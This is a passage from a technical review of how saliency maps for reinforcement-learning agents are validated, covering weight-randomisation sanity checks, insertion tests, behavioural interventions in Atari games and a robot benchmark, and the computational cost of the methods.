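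Comparing algorithms requires states from each of them. Four algorithms at three stages of training give 12 sets, or 600 states at 50 per set. If one algorithm's agents give the bricks more attention on all 12 sets, the difference does not depend on which agents' games the states came from. If they do so only on their own states, they may have reached positions where the bricks matter more. For Breakout, the most useful additions would be states from DQN and QR-DQN agents near 1 million and 4 million steps, where the fixed and generated measurements disagree.

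## Checking the methods against the network and against each other

Choosing states carefully helps little if the saliency map shows nothing about the network. No correct map is available for a Breakout agent, so researchers check the maps indirectly, without changing the game. They scramble the network's weights, reveal parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, compare several methods, or ask people to use the maps.

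### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network at all. Their test compares a trained network's map with the map from the same network after its weights are randomised. In the cascading version, they randomise the output layer first, then the layer before it, and so on back to the first layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

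In a second test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a normally trained network.

On image classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the layers, failed the first test because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

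Methods that multiply each slope by the pixel's brightness gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the absolute values of the old and new maps were still rank-correlated. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

The picture itself can make the maps from a trained network and a random one look similar. Suppose four pixels are black and two are white, and the slopes at the white pixels are 0.8 and 0.3 in the trained network and 0.2 and 0.6 in the random one. Multiplying each slope by the pixel's brightness gives zero at the four black pixels in both maps. The rank correlation between the maps is then 0.92, although the two networks rank the white pixels in opposite order. Most of a Breakout frame is black, so the problem could be severe there.

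Plain gradients can pick up edges too. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. Pixels in a uniform area share the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient, but the pattern changes at an edge. SmoothGrad passes the test, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that its map ends up resembling the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

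LRP deserves particular attention because Beylier and colleagues relied on it for their main results. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps of an image classifier still show the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network have been randomised. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 could contribute to this because it can make relevance from different starting points more alike at each layer. Suppose one neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first of two neurons below and 30% to the second, while another splits its relevance 40% to 60%. If the next layer down divides relevance in the same proportions, the splits become 61% to 39% and 52% to 48%. The gap between the two starting points shrinks from 30 percentage points to 9, and a third such layer would reduce it to 2.7. In a deep network, the map may therefore depend very little on where the relevance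 started.

The usual Atari network has only four layers between the pixels and the output layer, so the effect should be weaker there. An attention trajectory also includes a rough version of the randomisation test, since its first checkpoint is an untrained network. The Breakout profiles moved far from that starting point, so they can't reflect only the picture. But this comparison changes all the layers at once, so it can't show whether the maps depend on the output layer, which chooses the action.

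### When an unchanged map is correct

A method can produce the same map for a trained network and a random one even if it is perfectly sensitive to the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit on an empty background. A trained network should respond to the digit, but a random network may also respond to it because there is nothing else in the picture.

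They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which pictures the test uses. Their remedy is to average over the tasks t that a picture x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)],

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. If a method ignores the weights, Λ is zero for every choice of tasks.

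To test guided backpropagation this way, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. On whole digits, the trained network's maps now differed clearly from those of a random network. In another experiment, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps highlighted both. Plain gradients also passed these tests.

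This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. It doesn't show that the method works on ordinary photographs, because the test can't show whether an unchanged map there is right or wrong. Yona and Greenfeld judged their examples by eye and conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Pong poses the same problem as the digits, because nearly every bright object in it matters. A more informative test would use an object that one network relies on and another ignores. The hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues come close to this. The blur method's success with them is better evidence for the method than a map that merely changes when the network's weights change.

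### A randomisation test on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied these checks to agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained one DQN agent for each of four games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout) and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states per game.

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time and records the value of the chosen action.
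- Noise Sensitivity is the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA looks for effects specific to the chosen action, as described earlier.
- RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and scores each pixel by the average output when it is visible.
- LIME divides the picture into regions, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the visible regions. The researchers tried three ways of drawing the regions.

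Most of the methods clearly depended on the weights. LIME did well on two measures of similarity but badly on a third, which compares edges. This is probably because LIME uses the same regions before and after the weights are randomised, so the regions' borders stay in place whatever the network does. A method can therefore seem to fail because of how researchers measure similarity.

Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem because its maps changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the squared changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the weights.

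Squaring helps to explain this. Blurring a patch changes the last hidden layer, and the output weights turn that change into changes in the action scores. If the weights are random, the expected sum of the squared score changes is proportional to the squared size of the change in the hidden layer. A patch whose blurring strongly disturbs this layer therefore tends to get a high score under almost any output weights. Such a map can still show what the network detects, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent chooses.

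The same concern applies even more strongly to the gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps in the study by Beylier and colleagues. These maps all measure the last hidden layer directly, so scrambling the output layer would not change them.

### Revealing the picture in order of saliency

Input degradation tests whether the pixels with the highest scores actually have the largest effect. Researchers remove pixels from the most to the least salient and see how fast the output changes. Huber and colleagues considered this too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps in the first place, so they used the reverse procedure, called insertion:

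1. Replace the whole picture with black or with random noise.
2. Restore the 84 most salient pixels, about 1.2% of the picture, and record the output for the action that the agent chose in the original state.
3. Repeat until the picture is complete, and calculate the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that the output rose earlier.

They represented the value of the situation by the action's Q-value divided by its Q-value in the original state, and the choice of action by the advantage. The table gives the best method for each measure, with the score of a random saliency map in brackets.

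| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Noise Sensitivity 0.38 (0.40) |
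| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

With black as the starting picture, SARFA was best for the advantage in three games, and Occlusion Sensitivity was best or close to it for the Q-value in the same three. Results were much weaker with noise. For the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, only RISE beat the random maps. For the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, no method did. But the margin was only 0.02 in both cases, and scores varied far more than that between states, so these are more fairly called ties.

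Huber and colleagues say the choice of method should depend partly on whether researchers want to explain the value of the state or the choice of action. They recommend SARFA for explaining the action, and Occlusion Sensitivity or RISE for explaining the state's value. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the game score, whereas maps from the other methods regularly did. This makes sense because the score helps to predict future points but seldom affects the best move.

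The second factor is the type of perturbation. When the researchers changed the patches in Occlusion Sensitivity from black to grey, its Q-value result in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 on the noise test but fell from 3.08 to 0.32 on the black test, below the result for random maps. SARFA showed the same reversal when blurred circles replaced black ones. A method may therefore score well mainly because it disturbs the picture in a similar way to the test. Blurring is supposed to avoid this dependence, but it did not remove it.

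The ranking is less certain than the two factors. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose those that did well on the insertion test itself, using ten states, which gave the methods an advantage over the random maps. They also used only one agent per game, and the ranking did not hold in Breakout, where LIME did best on most measures.

A larger area is also probably not always better. The researchers divide each Q-value by the value for the original picture, so the curve ends at 1, and a curve that climbed steadily from zero would have an area below 1. A score of 5.65 suggests that the agent assigned partly revealed pictures Q-values several times as high as the original's. The map identified pixels with a strong effect, but that effect may occur only in incomplete pictures.

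*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes remove-and-retrain, a way to avoid the problem of unnatural pictures. Researchers delete the most salient pixels from the training images and train new classifiers on what is left. If the saliency map was right, the new classifiers should do much worse. The results would be hard to interpret if the test were applied to agents. If researchers removed the ball from Pong, a new agent could learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead, and its success would not show whether the first agent used the ball.

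Redundant cues also limit what insertion can show. If either the ball or the opponent's paddle is enough to bring the output to its full value, a map that ranks the ball first will score about as well as one that ranks the paddle first. A high score therefore doesn't show that a map's ranking is the only good one, though a low score is evidence against the ranking for that output and kind of disturbance.

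### Repeating the analysis with other maps

A third check is whether different methods lead to the same conclusion. Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method, using five agents per algorithm for the Atari games and 50 agents for each version of their custom Pong.

The broad findings held across the methods. The four algorithms had different final attention profiles in Breakout and Space Invaders, and attention changed over training in roughly the same way. DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks under every method. In custom Pong, agents attended most to the first ball in the distractor version and to the second ball in the dual version, although LRP showed this difference most clearly.

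The amounts of saliency differed between LRP and the three alternatives. All three alternatives put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, and they assigned more to the agent's displayed score than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency from the paddle spreads onto the display when the paddle is near the top wall. That would be easy to test by using only frames with the paddle in the lower half of the court. If the score's share remained high, the hidden layer might be responding to the display, and LRP might assign the display less saliency because the units that respond to it contribute little to the output.

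SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a larger share for A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. Beylier and colleagues again suspect that saliency spreads, this time from the ball or the score display into the wall. Even a small spread could matter because the profiles exclude the background. If a map puts 20% of its saliency on the ball and 10% on the bricks, the ball has two thirds of their combined saliency. Moving five percentage points from the ball to the bricks reduces that to half. Another possibility is that SmoothGrad's noisy copies are unlike anything in the game, so the network responds unusually to their bricks.

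The evidence was weakest for the simulated arm. According to LRP, agents trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009). The gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but its p-value was above the 0.01 threshold. The LRP result was only just below that threshold, so the two results may not differ much, but the gradient result adds little support.

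When methods disagree about an amount, as they do here, researchers should not treat that amount as a property of the agent. Agreement is harder to interpret because the methods are not independent. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so its results are unlikely to differ completely from those of the plain gradient method. Adebayo and colleagues note that, in certain networks, one form of LRP is equivalent to multiplying gradients by the input. Beylier and colleagues also used the same object labels throughout, and their three alternatives all measured the same hidden layer. If large or bright objects attract saliency under every method, the four profiles could match because of that shared bias.

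The agreement that DQN attends to the bricks is more convincing, because A2C and PPO agents with the same architecture played the same game but ended up attending to the bricks less. A bias towards large objects alone would not produce that difference.

### Putting the maps in front of people

Researchers also test whether maps help people judge an agent. In the Breakout survey by Greydanus and colleagues, more students recognised the control agent as the more robust one after seeing the maps. Several said they had changed their minds after seeing that one agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

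The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Dots at the top of the screen have no role in Breakout, so a student who sees them highlighted can guess that something is wrong. A highlighted opponent's paddle in Pong would not raise the same suspicion. All the students also watched the plain videos before the maps, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the agents again.

For the control agent, the maps reduced the share of students who named the ball as its main source of information from 42% to 32%. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the maps showed the agent also tracking the paddle and bricks. If so, the students may have understood the agent better even though fewer gave the obvious answer.

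Iyer and colleagues, however, found that saliency maps did not significantly improve people's predictions of a Ms. Pac-Man agent's moves. Huber and colleagues, citing two studies from 2021, warn that simply showing users saliency maps may not be a suitable final explanation. They also point out that user studies may measure only how convincing a map looks. Even an inaccurate map can convince people. A study that finds no benefit is evidence that the map doesn't help those users with that task, but the map could still be accurate.

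### Passing every check without affecting play

A simple agent shows how a feature can do well on all these checks without influencing a single move. Let d be the brightness of the score display, and let b be 1 when the ball is above the paddle and −1 when it is below. The agent estimates

Q(up) = 10d + b and Q(down) = 10d − b.

The values of the two actions differ by 2b, so the agent moves towards the ball whatever the display shows. Yet the methods agree that the display matters more to the value of moving up, which is 11 when d = 1 and b = 1. The gradient is 10 for the display and 1 for the ball, removing each lowers the value by the same amounts, and LRP gives the display 91% of the relevance. Random weights would change the methods' maps, and revealing the display first brings the output most of the way to 11. A viewer might also find it reasonable that a player watches the score.

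Measuring the advantage instead of the Q-value would expose this case. But all these checks use recorded observations one at a time, so they don't measure how a changed choice affects the rest of the match. Blurring the ball might change the agent's choice in a third of frames, but if the agent sees the ball clearly a moment later and corrects its course, it can still return every shot. Blurring a different feature might change the choice in only one frame out of a hundred and still lose the match, if that frame always comes just before the ball reaches the paddle.

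## Experiments on whether attended features drive behaviour

In a behavioural test, researchers use a claim about what an agent relies on to predict how the agent will act in an altered environment. The test is informative only if rival explanations predict different actions.

In the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so researchers could not tell from play on those levels whether an agent was heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues recount that di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training, and that the agents avoided it and went to the end of the level.

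### How often researchers test their claims

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps or attention weights, and found 46 such claims in 11 of them.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object removal | 5 | 4 | 2 |
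| Attention weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims are based on the assumption that a bright region shows the agent's focus. They include two mentioned earlier, one that the Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent and one about "trip-wires" in Space Invaders.

Two of the three tested claims come from Annasamy and Sycara. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent did not collect the pellet and repeated its usual actions. They also inverted a triangular formation in Space Invaders, and the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear it. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Rupprecht and colleagues let the agent play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

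Testing was clearly rare, although the count may be slightly too low because it leaves out the test in which Mott and colleagues pasted extra fish into Seaquest.

Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims are too vague to test. They cite the statement that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. A more testable claim would be that the agent fires at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same position.

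### Turning a map into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend making claims testable by stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. One such claim about Breakout is that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

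Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead of painting over pixels. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set each object's position. The game then draws the image from the new state, which avoids the smeared and half-erased objects that perturbation maps rely on. However, the agent may still never have encountered that state.

A suitable intervention changes the game but preserves the feature that the claim is about. Mirroring the Breakout wall moves the tunnel but keeps it a tunnel, so an agent that recognises tunnels in general should respond to it in its new place. Atrey and colleagues call this a semantics-preserving intervention. A "fat-hand" intervention also changes something relevant that the experimenter didn't intend to change. For example, moving the player in a maze closer to one enemy also changes its distance from every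 other enemy and from the exits.

### Three claims about Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues applied this procedure to A2C agents trained for 40 million steps. They made gradient, blur and object-removal maps of the same altered states.

The researchers first tested the claim that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels. They shifted the wall sideways and measured saliency at the tunnel, which weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and, separately, mirroring the whole scene. The original saliency pattern did not reappear around the tunnel in either case, and they concluded that the pattern depended heavily on location.

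This is good evidence against a general tunnel detector, but it doesn't show that the agent fails to aim, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the ball went. An agent that learned to dig on only one side might aim well there and ignore tunnels elsewhere. A direct test would let the agent play on from each layout and compare how often the ball enters the tunnel with how often it reaches the same place when the wall has no gap.

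The second claim concerned Amidar, a game in which the player has to travel every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to look up where it is on a memorised route. The researchers altered the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They changed it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
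- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and reduced it by 1 to 20 at every step.

The results for the first 1,000 steps were averaged over 50 samples. Rewards differed from those in normal play under all four changes, usually because the agent died early, but saliency on the score followed almost the same course as in normal play.

The score therefore did matter, as the map suggested, but the experiment gives less support to the idea that the agent memorised a route and used the score to track its place along it. Such an agent should also play worse when the score never changes, but Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and random numbers, which make the score jump around, as the harmful changes. These unfamiliar jumps may simply have disturbed the network.

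The saliency of the score also revealed little about how much the agent's reward would fall. For object-removal maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the strongest relationship accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The paper describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but in its table only the one for the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20). The p-values are unreliable in any case, because successive steps of a game are not independent. The researchers also froze the reward and set saliency to zero after an agent died, which can create a correlation by itself.

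The third claim is that enemies near the player are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or further away. They report no substantial relationship between distance and saliency in either case.

In the blur maps from ordinary play, saliency was higher for nearer enemies, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 and only one was significant. The original relationship may have come from something else that accompanies a nearby enemy, such as the part of the board where encounters tend to happen. However, the second measurement had fewer observations for most enemies, so it could have missed a weak effect. It also did not measure whether the agent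 dodged.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish an explanation of behaviour alone. Three claims about two games are too few to show how often maps mislead, especially since the researchers picked claims about atypical, interesting or popular behaviour. But the Amidar result shows that similar maps can accompany quite different performance, which is a problem for anyone who explains an agent's play from a map alone.

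### Recolouring the bricks

Beylier and colleagues tested whether agents rely on the features they attend to. If they do, changing the bricks in Breakout should hurt DQN and QR-DQN agents, which attended heavily to the bricks, more than A2C and PPO agents.

The researchers changed the colour of the bricks and calculated the relative change in reward:

Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal,

where each r is the average reward over ten episodes. An agent whose reward falls from 400 to 20 gets −0.95. They repeated the test every million training steps on all ten agents of each algorithm. As mentioned at the start, only the DQN and QR-DQN agents suffered, with Δr approaching −1 at some stages of training.

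The control changes to the score display and the wall above the bricks covered a similar number of pixels but did no harm, so the number of changed pixels alone doesn't explain the damage to DQN and QR-DQN.

This is the best of the study's three behavioural tests because the prediction held and the control was sensible. It shows that the DQN and QR-DQN agents are vulnerable to a change in the bricks, but not that they need the information the bricks carry, because recolouring leaves every brick and gap in place. Units that respond to bricks may instead have received values they never received in training and overwhelmed the signal from the ball.

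Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the bricks' usual colour but using their layout from another moment of play. If the agent still returned the ball, it would not need the exact layout to move its paddle, and the unfamiliar colour would more likely have caused its earlier failure.

The A2C and PPO agents gave a fifth of their attention to the bricks but lost almost no performance when the bricks changed colour, so an agent can attend to a feature without needing it, at least in its usual colour. The comparison also involves only four algorithms, which differ in many ways besides their attention to bricks. The experiments with smaller replay buffers partly address this, because shrinking the buffer changed both attention and robustness within a single algorithm, DQN.

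### Telling reliance from unfamiliarity

An agent may fail in an altered game because the game has become too hard, which researchers can check by training new agents on the altered version. The modified Atari games in *HackAtari* (2024) include the frozen-opponent version of Pong mentioned earlier, called "Lazy Enemy". Agents trained on it learned to play it, both with PPO and with C51, an algorithm that estimates the distribution of returns. If agents trained on ordinary Pong do badly in Lazy Enemy, it isn't because the game has become unplayable.

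The HackAtari researchers also had people practise the original games and then play both versions. Their results are a useful standard because an agent's failure after a change is weak evidence of a flaw in the agent if experienced human players fail too.

Neither check identifies which part of the change caused the failure. When the opponent stands still, its position no longer indicates the ball's height, it appears in unusual places, and its later returns may come from different places and at different angles. Changing the game's memory, as Blüml and colleagues do, keeps the picture consistent with the game but does not separate these effects.

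Changing the same feature in several ways can help show whether an agent relies on it. Researchers could hide the opponent in one test, freeze it in another and move it at random in a third. Each change is unfamiliar in its own way, but all three break the link between the opponent and the ball. If all three ruined the agent's play and equally strange changes to other objects did not, the most plausible explanation would be that the agent relies on the opponent.

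### Two balls arriving together

The second test by Beylier and colleagues gives agents a choice between two balls in their custom Pong. The second ball is worthless in the distractor version and earns points in the dual version. In the 2024 version of the work, they generated 100 trajectories in which both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, more than a paddle's length apart, so the agent can hit at most one.

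In the later study, Beylier and colleagues gave the test to 20 trained agents per version. Agents most often hit the ball that had received more attention, which was the first ball for distractor agents and the second for dual agents. The distractor agents sometimes hit the worthless ball, which matches the attention they still gave it.

Beylier and colleagues interpret this as an unintended strategy that the attention profile revealed. A simpler possibility is that the agents had trouble telling the balls apart. On the screen, the first ball is nearly white, with red, green and blue values of (236, 236, 236), and the second is yellow (255, 255, 0), but the agents receive greyscale images. The usual conversion adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue, which gives the balls similar brightness values of 236 and 226. An agent that confused them would attend to the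 worthless ball and sometimes hit it.

The agents' preferences show that they could partly tell the balls apart, perhaps with the help of the opponent's paddle. Repeating the experiment with one bright ball and one much darker ball would show how much confusion between the balls contributes to the results.

Beylier and colleagues also report that swapping the balls' colours did not alter the agents' preferences. However, the supporting experiment shows the attention profiles of 20 newly trained agents per version but not which balls those agents hit, so it is evidence only for the claim about attention.

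Another reason to doubt that attention caused the choices is that the reward differed between the versions and could have shaped attention and choice separately. Suppose distractor agents give the second ball 30% of their attention and hit it in 35% of trials, while dual agents give it 60% and hit it in 70%. Attention and choice would then correlate strongly across all the agents, even if agents within each version that attend more to the second ball are no more likely to hit it.

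Calculating the correlation separately for each version would remove this effect of the reward, but not other common causes, such as how well each agent had learned. A stronger test would be to suppress the hidden units that respond to the second ball and see whether the same agent chose differently.

### Changing only the displayed score

A less prominent experiment in the 2024 work comes closer to showing causation. Agents trained on the dual version had paid more attention to the displayed scores than other agents, so Beylier and colleagues tested whether the display affected which ball the agents hit. They repeated the two-ball test with every combination of an opponent's score from 0 to 20 and an agent's score from 0 to 40. Each of the 50 agents played 100 trajectories for each of the 861 combinations, or 86,100 trials.

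The displayed scores influenced which ball the agents hit, but the effect differed between agents. The researchers sorted agents with similar patterns into five groups. Agents in one group mostly hit the first ball until their own displayed score approached 40, close to the end of the game at 41, and then tended to choose the second. In another group, the preference depended on whether the opponent's score was above or below 10.

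Here the same agents faced the same trajectories and only the display changed, so a consistent difference in their choices must come from the display. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the researchers standardised each agent's results. An agent whose preference moved between 49% and 51% could produce the same pattern as one whose preference moved between 10% and 90%. Clustering sorts agents into groups whether or not distinct types exist.

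Recolouring the score display in Breakout is a weak test of whether agents use the score, because the network may still recognise a digit in a new colour. When researchers changed the number instead, agents behaved differently in both Amidar and the two-ball game.

### Agents trained with moving buttons

The third test by Beylier and colleagues concerned the simulated arms that press coloured buttons. To check whether the buttons' fixed positions had led the agents to rely on their body sense, the researchers trained another group with buttons that shifted at random by 10 cm.

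After 50 million steps, the agents with moving buttons attended to the buttons significantly more than the agents with fixed buttons did (p = 0.009). The group averages were 1.31 standard deviations apart (d = −1.31, negative because the fixed-button group attended less). Beylier and colleagues call their test a paired t-test, which would be odd for separately trained agents. The reported numbers match an unpaired t-test on two groups of ten, which gives t = 1.31 × √(10/2) ≈ 2.93 and, with 18 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.009.

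The groups also differed greatly in skill. The agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average (standard deviation 0.25), while those with moving buttons scored −4.5 (standard deviation 12.0). Beylier and colleagues attribute the gap to the moving-button task being harder. That is reasonable, but they were still comparing agents that had mastered a task with agents that had mostly failed to learn one. Extra attention to the buttons might be typical of agents that haven't yet learned to press them.

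Researchers could measure the fixed-button agents at an early checkpoint, when their scores were also around −4.5. If those agents already attended less to the buttons, skill would be a less likely explanation. Training the other group until it could do the task would be a better test. The repetition with gradients was inconclusive.

Unlike the other two experiments, this one changes the training environment and measures attention, so it can show that the task shapes attention but not that attention to the buttons drives the presses. A more direct test would move the buttons after training agents with fixed ones and record where the arm reaches. If it reached for the old positions, the agents would be relying on remembered locations.

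### Following a robot through a whole task

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measured how losing an input affects everything that follows. The study used OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm from four inputs: a fixed camera, a camera on the wrist, the arm's own position and movement, and a written instruction. The model learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but the method can also be used on reinforcement-learning agents because it needs only a policy that acts in an environment. Kim and Park tested the model on 30 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation.

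The procedure has four steps:

1. Record one successful run of the task and divide it into phases at points where the robot's movements change markedly. The model plans eight actions at a time, so phases can begin only where it receives new inputs. Most tasks had four or five phases.
2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block, such as the wrist camera in phase 2. Five phases and four inputs give 20 blocks.
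3. Restart the task and replace the inputs in some blocks with uninformative ones. Images become an average image, the arm's state becomes an average state, and the instruction becomes an empty text. The robot acts on these inputs, and its next observation comes from wherever it has ended up.
4. Estimate each block's Shapley value for success by restoring the blocks one at a time in 128 random orders.

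On small artificial problems with known answers, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03 and a rank correlation with the true values above 0.89.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once from one phase to the next. In the tasks that varied the objects, the wrist camera mattered early and the fixed camera gained importance towards the end. In the tasks that varied the goal, the instruction mattered most at the start. An attention profile averaged over the whole run would hide these changes.

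Replacing the average images with grey images, blur or noise changed the size of the credits, but the rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations between 0.734 and 0.816. Unfamiliar inputs could still affect all four versions in the same way.

Kim and Park also compared their ranking with one based on how much each replacement changed the robot's immediate action, which is close to what a perturbation map measures. They replaced the top one to five blocks and recorded how much success the robot lost, then kept only those blocks and recorded how much success remained. Higher values are better in both columns of the table.

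| Basis of the ranking | Loss when top blocks are replaced | Success when only top blocks are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for final success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Success lost when one block is replaced | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Rankings based on final success identified the critical inputs better than the ranking based on the immediate change in action. They had an advantage because the researchers used the same kind of replacement and the same measure of success to make and test them. The ranking based on immediate change still did far better than chance, achieving about three quarters of the best ranking's improvement over a random order in the first column. An agent's sensitivity to an input at a single moment is therefore a useful but imperfect clue to whether the task requires that input.

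The simpler success-based method, which replaces one block at a time, did about as well as Shapley values in the first column. Most of the benefit there seems to come from running the task to its end rather than from averaging over many combinations. The low values in the second column show that a few blocks were rarely enough to complete a task.

### Inputs that can replace each other

Redundant cues can mislead behavioural tests as well as saliency maps. Suppose a Pong agent can locate the ball either directly or from the opponent's paddle, and returns the following shares of shots:

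| | Opponent visible | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ball visible | 95% | 93% |
| Ball hidden | 90% | 5% |

Hiding both objects lowers performance by 90 percentage points, but hiding either one alone lowers it by at most 5, so each looks dispensable when tested separately. The interaction between the two cues is 95 − 93 − 90 + 5 = −83 points, and the negative sign means that each can largely replace the other. In contrast, hiding the opponent alone ruined the play of the agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested.

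Kim and Park calculated this interaction for pairs of blocks from different phases, averaging over which other blocks were available. It was negative for about 31% of pairs. In those pairs, restoring the later input raised the chance of success by 0.025 when the earlier input was available and by 0.082 when it was not. They highlight this 3.3-fold increase, but it largely follows from selecting pairs with a negative interaction, since these are by definition the pairs in which the later input adds more when the earlier one is missing.

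A better test rechecked some of the strongest pairs using new combinations of inputs. The 38 pairs that had looked redundant still had a negative average interaction (−0.066), compared with 0.006 for 60 control pairs, so the redundancy is real but modest. In 52 other pairs, the two inputs strengthened each other, with an average interaction of 0.182.

The researchers then examined what happened after the robot lost an early input. The later input helped the robot still complete the task in 81.3% of cases for the redundant pairs, compared with 18.8% for control pairs. Part of this gap is again due to how the pairs were selected. In 62.5% of the redundant cases, the robot still succeeded without the later input returning it to its original path.

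The result of a behavioural test can therefore depend on what it measures. The early input appears important if researchers compare movements, because the robot takes another route without it, but it can appear unnecessary if they compare success, because a later input made up for the loss. The robot returned towards its original path in half of the control pairs, so this return is poor evidence that a later input made up for the lost one.

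These results come from one model in simulation, with a single successful run per task as the reference. Kim and Park also compared the robot's position with the reference position at the same moment, so a robot that followed the reference route a few seconds late would count as having left it.

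## What the analysis costs

Saliency methods spend most of their computing time running the agent's network, so the number of runs gives a fair estimate of the cost. A pass here is one run of one state through the network, either forwards from the pixels or backwards towards them. For a whole study,

cost = agents × checkpoints × states × passes per state + collecting and labelling states + storing checkpoints.

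The first part is a number of passes. The others come in different units, such as hours of labelling or gigabytes of storage.

### Passes per state

Suppose a study like the Breakout comparison, with ten agents for each of four algorithms, trains every agent for 10 million steps. If researchers measure 200 checkpoints of each agent on 50 states, they have to run the analysis 400,000 times (40 agents × 200 checkpoints × 50 states).

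| Method | Passes per state | Passes for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 | 400,000 |
| LRP map of one output | 1 | 400,000 |
| Removing each of Breakout's four labelled objects | 4 | 1.6 million |
| Exact Shapley values for the four objects | 16 | 6.4 million |
| SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies | 20 | 8 million |
| Blurring at every fifth pixel | 289 | 116 million |
| LRP profile with a separate map for each selected unit | up to 513 | up to 205 million |
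| Blurring at every pixel | 7,056 | 2.8 billion |

The counts leave out the forward pass required before each backward pass, and the pass on the unaltered picture that the blurring and removal methods use for comparison. The figure of 289 is 17 positions across multiplied by 17 down on an 84-by-84 picture.

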